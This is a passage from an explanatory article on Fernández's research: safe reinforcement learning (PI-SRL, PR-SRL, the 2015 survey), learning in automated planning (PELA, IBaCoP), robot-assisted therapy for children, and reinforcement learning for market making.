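- A safe teacher must exist. When the researchers used a teacher that sometimes crashed, PR-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy and crashed much less than PI-SRL, but it did not avoid crashes completely. With a teacher that crashed constantly, both algorithms performed much worse.

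All of these experiments took place in simulation. Both papers leave tests on real machines to future work.

### The 2015 survey

García and Fernández published their survey of the field, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), between these two papers. The survey defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is also important to perform reasonably well, respect safety constraints, or both. These requirements may apply during learning, deployment or both. The definition therefore covers a robot that crashes hundreds of times in training but never afterwards, as well as one that must never crash.

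They divide the field into two branches. Methods in the first change the objective, meaning the quantity that the learner tries to maximise:

- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose worst possible return is highest.
- Risk-sensitive methods often maximise E(R) − βω, where E(R) is the expected return, ω (omega) is a measure of risk and β (beta) is the weight on it.
- Constrained methods maximise the expected return within limits, for example on how much the return may vary.
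- A few other methods borrow measures from finance, such as value at risk.

Methods in the second branch keep the ordinary objective and change how the learner explores. Some give the learner prior knowledge, demonstrations or advice from a teacher, and others use a measure of risk to guide exploration. PI-SRL and an early version of PR-SRL from 2013 are in this branch, among the methods in which the learner asks for help. Many methods in the first branch, by contrast, aim for a safe final policy but do little to prevent accidents during learning.

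An example from Matthias Heger shows how much the choice of objective can matter. In a problem with three states, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ, so the first is better by one point under the ordinary criterion. But in the worst case the first policy returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. The second is therefore better by 266 points under the worst-case criterion.

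The worst-case criterion can be far too cautious. Heger's version of Q-learning lowers its estimate of an action's value in a given state whenever an outcome is worse than that estimate, and never raises it again. One very unlikely accident can therefore rule out the action permanently. Chris Gaskett tested the algorithm in a grid with a cliff and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

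García and Fernández also criticise variance as a measure of risk. It penalises unusually good results as much as unusually bad ones, and it can understate disasters that are rare but severe. A dangerous policy can also have a low variance. In their example, a grid from Geibel and Wysotzki, reaching a goal earns 1 and everything else, including reaching an error state, earns 0. A policy that heads straight for an error state earns 0 almost every time, so its variance is close to zero. The worst-case criterion does not help either, because every policy has the same worst outcome.

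This is a good argument against using variance alone, but a weaker one against subtracting it from the expected return, as risk-sensitive methods do. Suppose a policy reaches a goal 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is 0.9 and its variance is 0.09. A policy that always fails has an expected return and variance of 0. It would score higher than the first policy only if β, the weight on variance, exceeded 10.

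The survey recommends measures of risk that work in any domain and gives the learner's familiarity with a state as an example. That is the authors' own approach, and they acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the warning may come too late. They list several open problems:

- Researchers need risk measures that apply to many kinds of task. The existing ones have such different aims that it is hard to design a common benchmark.
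- No method yet combined early detection of immediate danger with a learned estimate of long-term risk. García and Fernández suggest that a teacher could protect the learner until its own risk estimates become reliable.
- Few methods could handle continuous actions as well as continuous states.
- Most methods worked without a model of the environment, although a model would let the learner predict the consequences of an action before trying it. Building the model safely is itself a problem, because that also requires exploration.

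### The field since 2015

Researchers still cite the survey. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, both from 2026, cite it alongside a newer review of the field.

Constrained methods have become much more prominent since the survey appeared. García and Fernández called them an intuitively natural solution, but warned that many constrained problems were computationally intractable and that the right limits were hard to choose. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) organize all of *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* around these methods. A constrained MDP adds one or more costs to the usual rewards and limits the expected total of each cost. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel and incur a cost for each collision.

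The safety chapter of the introductory book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives constrained MDPs a central place. It covers Lagrangian methods, which turn a limit into a penalty that grows while the learner exceeds the limit. It also covers shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, and control barrier functions, which keep a system within a set of safe states. A shield does a similar job to the teacher in PI-SRL, but it typically relies on an explicit safety rule and some knowledge of how the system behaves. PI-SRL needs neither, but it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar state from a dangerous one.

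Researchers have also begun to study safety when several learners act at once, whereas the 2015 survey used the standard single-learner model. Three of the five open problems that Kushwaha and colleagues propose concern groups of learners.

### Attacks on learning systems

PI-SRL and PR-SRL protect a learner from its own exploration. García and Fernández have also worked with Rubén Majadas on adversarial reinforcement learning, which deals with deliberate attacks. An attacker might tamper with a robot's sensor readings so that a good policy chooses bad actions. Fernández's publication list includes a 2020 paper by the three of them on learning attack policies and a 2024 paper on detecting attacks, *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*.

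In Fernández's papers with García, safety means avoiding damage or injury to the learner, the system it controls or anything else around it. His professional web page has no statement about the risks of AI in general, its ethics or its regulation.

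## Planning, robots and applied learning

Automated planning avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but someone has to supply a model of what each action does. *A review of machine learning for automated planning* (Jiménez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2012), which Fernández co-wrote, covers the ways machine learning can help. It reports that accurate models are hard to write and that general-purpose planners perform poorly on large problems. Fernández has worked on both difficulties.

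### Learning from failed plans

A standard planner assumes that every action works. When an action fails, the program usually computes a new plan from its current state. This doesn't help if that state is a dead end, from which no plan leads to the goal. The planner also keeps no record of what went wrong, so it makes the same mistake next time.

Celorrio, Fernández and Borrajo (2008), in *The PELA Architecture*, added learning to this cycle. (Celorrio is Sergio Jiménez, Fernández's co-author on the later papers, under his second surname.) The fuller account is by Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo (2013), in *Integrating Planning, Execution, and Learning to Improve Plan Execution*. PELA repeats four steps:

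1. A planner computes a plan from a simple model in which each action has one certain outcome.
2. The program carries out the plan one action at a time and records the state, the action and the result. The result is a success if the new state matches the model, a failure if it doesn't but the planner can find another way to the goal, and a dead end if it can't.
3. For each action, a learning algorithm builds a decision tree that predicts the result from the facts that held beforehand.
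4. PELA adds these predictions to the model, and the planner uses the new model for its next plan.

In one test problem, a car might get a flat tyre on any stretch of road and could replace it only in places with a spare. After 352 moves, the tree for driving contained a single test, which was whether the destination had a spare. Of the 226 moves to places with a spare, 97 succeeded and 129 ended in a flat tyre that the car could replace. Of the 126 moves to places without one, 62 succeeded and 64 led to a dead end.

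PELA can turn these counts into a cost called fragility. For an action that succeeded s times in n attempts, it is:

fragility = −log((1 + s) / (2 + n))

The added 1 and 2 give an untried action a success probability of one half. For moves to places with a spare, the estimated probability is 98/228, or 0.43, and the fragility is about 0.84. Fragility uses a logarithm because planners are much better at minimising a sum than at maximising a product. The probability that two such moves both succeed is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18, and their fragilities add up to about 1.69.

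If any move in a branch of the tree led to a dead end, PELA sets the cost to 999,999,999. The planner will then take almost any detour through places with spares. This rule is crude, since one dead end among thousands of successes would produce the same cost. Heger's version of Q-learning is similarly pessimistic.

Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo tested PELA in a simulator on six kinds of problem, with 450 attempts at each. They also tried a second version, which stores probabilities instead of costs and uses a planner that can reason about them. The numbers of problems solved were:

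| Problem | No learning | PELA with costs | PELA with probabilities | Correct probabilities supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 443 | 450 | 390 | 390 |
| Blocks with a slippery gripper | 369 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Planetary rovers | 450 | 421 | 270 | 270 |
| Factory orders (dead ends) | 0 | 90 | 300 | 450 |
| Flat tyres (dead ends) | 5 | 50 | 373 | 304 |
| Satellites (dead ends) | 0 | 300 | 300 | 420 |

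The planner without learning succeeded in 5 of 1,350 attempts on the three problems with dead ends, compared with 440 and 973 for the two versions of PELA. The researchers had chosen or altered all six problems so that the shortest plan was not the safest. The table therefore shows how much a planner can lose by ignoring risk, but not how often such losses occur in practice.

In the rover problem, by contrast, learning brought no benefit because failures did no lasting harm and a new plan took little time to compute. PELA with costs solved fewer problems, and its total planning time on the solved ones rose from about 28,000 seconds to 350,000.

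PELA also needs exploration, and neither acting at random nor always following the planner worked on every problem. A rover acting at random almost never drives to a site, takes a sample and transmits the data in the right order, so it learns nothing about transmitting. A program that always follows its planner may never try safer alternatives. For the main test, the researchers had PELA act at random a quarter of the time and follow the planner otherwise. In another test, PELA updated its model after every 50 actions. In that test, always following the planner was useless on the tyre problem, because the car kept taking the shortest route, but it was the only setting that worked for the satellites.

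PELA learns how reliable an action is, but a person still has to write down what the action is meant to do. Fernández's more recent work with Alba Gragera and Ángel García-Olaya addresses that manual step. He lists a 2023 paper on repairing planning models that leave out some of an action's effects, and a 2025 paper on building planning models by combining large language models with conventional engineering tools.

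### Choosing planners for each problem

Even a planner that wins a competition does worse than others on some problems. *The IBaCoP Planning System* (Cenamor, de la Rosa and Fernández, 2016) describes a program that uses machine learning to choose several existing planners and runs them one after another.

They started with 28 planners and the problems from the 2011 International Planning Competition. They kept the 11 planners that were the best in at least one of the 14 problem domains, counting both plan quality and speed. Two of the 11 had finished only 17th and 22nd overall, but each was the best at one kind of problem.

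The researchers then ran the eleven planners on more than 1,200 training tasks. (The paper gives 1,251, but its counts of successful and failed runs imply 1,281.) They described each task by 89 features, such as the number of goals, the number of possible actions and quick estimates of the distance to the goal. They trained a model on these data to predict whether a given planner would solve a given task. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 62% for always predicting success. The 93% probably overstates the model's accuracy on new tasks, because the researchers split the data at random, so the training data usually included other planners' results on the task being tested.

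For a new problem, the version called IBaCoP2 uses the model to rank the planners by their predicted chance of success, then runs the top five for up to six minutes each. IBaCoP2 won the 2014 competition's sequential satisficing track, in which a planner has half an hour per problem and scores more for better plans.

Cenamor and colleagues later ran the 2014 problems again and compared different ways of choosing planners. The maximum score was 280:

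| Planners used | Score |
|---|---|
| Five with the best predictions (IBaCoP2) | 216.5 |
| All eleven, with equal time (IBaCoP) | 215.3 |
| Jasper, a single competitor | 182.1 |
| Five of the eleven, chosen at random | 177.6 |
| Mercury, a single competitor | 177.6 |
| The same five every time, chosen on training results | 168.8 |
| All 28, with equal time | 165.7 |
| The top eleven from 2011, with equal time | 158.3 |

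When only five planners could run, choosing them by the predictions scored almost 40 points more than choosing them at random. But running all eleven worked just as well and needed no predictions. IBaCoP2 scored 213.4 with the 34 features it used in the competition, slightly less than plain IBaCoP. Most of the advantage over other planners therefore came from the first step, picking eleven that complement each other.

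The predictions also seem to work better in familiar domains. Seven of the 14 domains in the 2014 test had appeared in the training data. IBaCoP2 scored about 6 points more than plain IBaCoP in total across those seven, and about 4.5 points less across the seven new ones. The differences are small, and most of the loss came from one domain, but they fit the suspicion that 93% is too optimistic for new kinds of problem.

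The method has outlasted its original planners. *Hapori IBaCoP2 (IPC-2023)* describes an entry in the 2023 competition that applies it to a newer set.

### A therapy session in three layers

Children with cerebral palsy or a nerve injury from birth may need long courses of arm exercises, and they often get bored. NAOTherapist uses a small humanoid robot, the NAO, to demonstrate exercises for the child to copy. Gonzalez, Pulido and Fernández (2017), in *A three-layer planning architecture for the autonomous control of rehabilitation therapies*, explain how the system works without a remote operator. They designed it with doctors at the Virgen del Rocío University Hospital in Seville.

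The top layer plans the course of therapy. A doctor sets a target for each of five objectives, such as positioning an arm or using both hands together, and excludes exercises that could injure the child. Each exercise in the database has a rating from 0 to 3 for each objective. One exercise takes 1.3 minutes and contributes 2 points to arm positioning, so five different exercises like it would meet a target of 10. It is fairly intense, at 60 on a scale of 100, so the planner can use it only in the main part of the session, between the warm-up and the cool-down.

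The planner favours exercises that bring the totals closest to the targets and penalises those it has used in other sessions. With demanding targets and 70 exercises, it planned ten sessions in 2.7 seconds. When it tried the exercises in a fixed order, it had not finished after half an hour. If no exercise in the database fits, the planner specifies what a new one would have to provide.

The middle layer runs the session. A second planner turns the list of exercises into a sequence of actions for the robot, such as demonstrating a pose. A Kinect depth sensor tracks the child's body, and the program compares the child's pose with the robot's, using a tolerance set for that child. As in PELA, the program checks before each new action whether the situation matches the plan's prediction. If it doesn't, the planner makes a new plan from the actual situation.

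To move the robot, the bottom layer breaks each action into simple instructions, such as raising the arms or changing the colour of the eyes, and the robot's own software works out how to move the joints. Only this layer depends on the particular robot, so Gonzalez and colleagues could also try the system on two other robots.

### A study with eight children

Unlike PELA and IBaCoP, NAOTherapist has been used to treat patients. *A Socially Assistive Robotic Platform for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation* (Pulido, Suárez-Mejías and colleagues, 2019) reports a four-month study of eight children at the Seville hospital. Six had cerebral palsy and two had obstetric brachial plexus palsy, a nerve injury that occurs during birth. After their traditional treatment, the children had sessions with the robot, in which they played a pose-copying game and another based on the memory game Simon. Staff chose the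 exercises for each child, and the robot then ran the session by itself.

Clinicians assessed the children three times. On the Mallet scale, which grades shoulder movement, the average was 17.4 at the first two assessments and 18.5 at the third. Six children gained between one and three points, and two stayed the same. Only two children had scores on QUEST, which tests the quality of arm and hand movements, and they gained 2.9 and 0.4 points. None of the eight changed level on the Manual Ability Classification System, which describes how well a child handles everyday objects.

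The children liked the robot. They rated its usefulness at 4.6 out of 5 by the end, and six of them preferred the Simon game. All the relatives wanted the sessions to continue, and five of the eight said they had noticed an improvement. Two of the three clinicians agreed, but the third thought there had been too few sessions and patients to tell.

The third clinician's caution seems right, because the study had no comparison group and every child had the treatments in the same order. The gains could have come from the robot, the exercises, growing older or getting used to the tests. The two children who attended only half the sessions did not improve, which might suggest that the sessions worked, but children who are doing well or whose families are more committed may also attend more often.

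*Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation*, by Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek, reports a trial that randomly assigned 33 stroke patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus training with either a robot or a computer. The computer group makes it possible to distinguish the robot's effect from that of extra practice.

In 2024, Fernández and colleagues published a version of NAOTherapist with more game elements. They evaluated it at an intensive therapy camp. Patients at such camps may have up to six hours of rehabilitation a day.

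### CLARC and Inrobics

Fernández was also UC3M's contact for the robot CLARC, according to *Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M)*, a page from the European robotics programme ECHORD. CLARC helps doctors carry out geriatric assessments, which are broad examinations of older patients' health and abilities. His publications on it include a 2019 paper on the difficulties of using automated planning for these assessments and a 2022 account of a hospital pilot.

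Fernández is also chief scientific officer of Inrobics, the therapy-robot company he co-founded. His biography mentions robots in rehabilitation hospitals but gives no numbers. A study record, *Hospital and Home Rehabilitation Based on Social Care Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, lists Inrobics Social Robotics as the sponsor of a programme of arm exercises for children that combines robot sessions in a clinic with training at home. This is evidence that the company is testing its product with patients, but not that hospitals use it routinely.

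### Markets, charging stations and recorded data

Fernández received his JPMorgan awards in 2020 and 2021, as he was beginning to publish on financial markets. Besides the study that compared simulated markets, he has written a series of papers on market making with Óscar Fernández Vicente and García. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. If it buys at €99.95 and sells at €100.05, it earns 10 cents on each pair of trades. But it can lose money if it buys more than it sells. If it holds 1,000 shares and the price falls by €1, it loses €1,000, the profit from 10,000 pairs of trades.

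A reinforcement learning program could learn to set the two prices, with profit as the reward and a penalty for holding too much stock. The first paper, from 2021, places such programs in a simulated stock market, and one from 2023 focuses on managing the stock they hold. The 2025 paper, like PRQ-Learning, aims to use several policies, but in a market that keeps changing. It weights the policies by discounted Thompson sampling, which favours options in proportion to their chance of being the best and gradually gives old results less influence. The 2026 paper looks for a Pareto front, a set of strategies in which none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A trader could then choose, for example, between higher profit and lower risk.

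Fernández has also applied reinforcement learning in several other fields. With Ana Iglesias and others, he worked on a teaching program that learned by trial and error how to teach database design. With Francisco Martínez-Gil and Miguel Lozano, he simulated crowds in which each pedestrian is a separate learner. A 2019 paper applied reinforcement learning to insurance prices.

His work on energy uses other methods. A 2025 paper in the journal *Energy Policy* models the electric vehicle market as many interacting agents and covers public policy, infrastructure and consumer behaviour. Two shorter papers from the same year use evolutionary algorithms to decide where to put petrol and charging stations. These algorithms repeatedly vary the best solutions found so far.

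Fernández has also worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Because the program doesn't act while it learns, it can't crash anything, but it also can't try an action to find out what happens. It may therefore greatly overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. In 2023, he and colleagues published a method for measuring how uncertain such estimates are.

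Data quality matters a great deal, and knowing in advance whether a dataset is good enough would save time. The 2024 paper that Fernández wrote with Stone and others, after his visit to Texas, represents datasets as images and uses them to predict how well a program will learn. IBaCoP similarly predicts how a planner will perform before running it. The 2025 successor to the 2024 paper, by Enrique Mateos-Melero, Miguel Iglesias Alcázar, Raquel Fuentetaja and Fernández, uses image-based measures to guide a genetic algorithm that makes datasets smaller.
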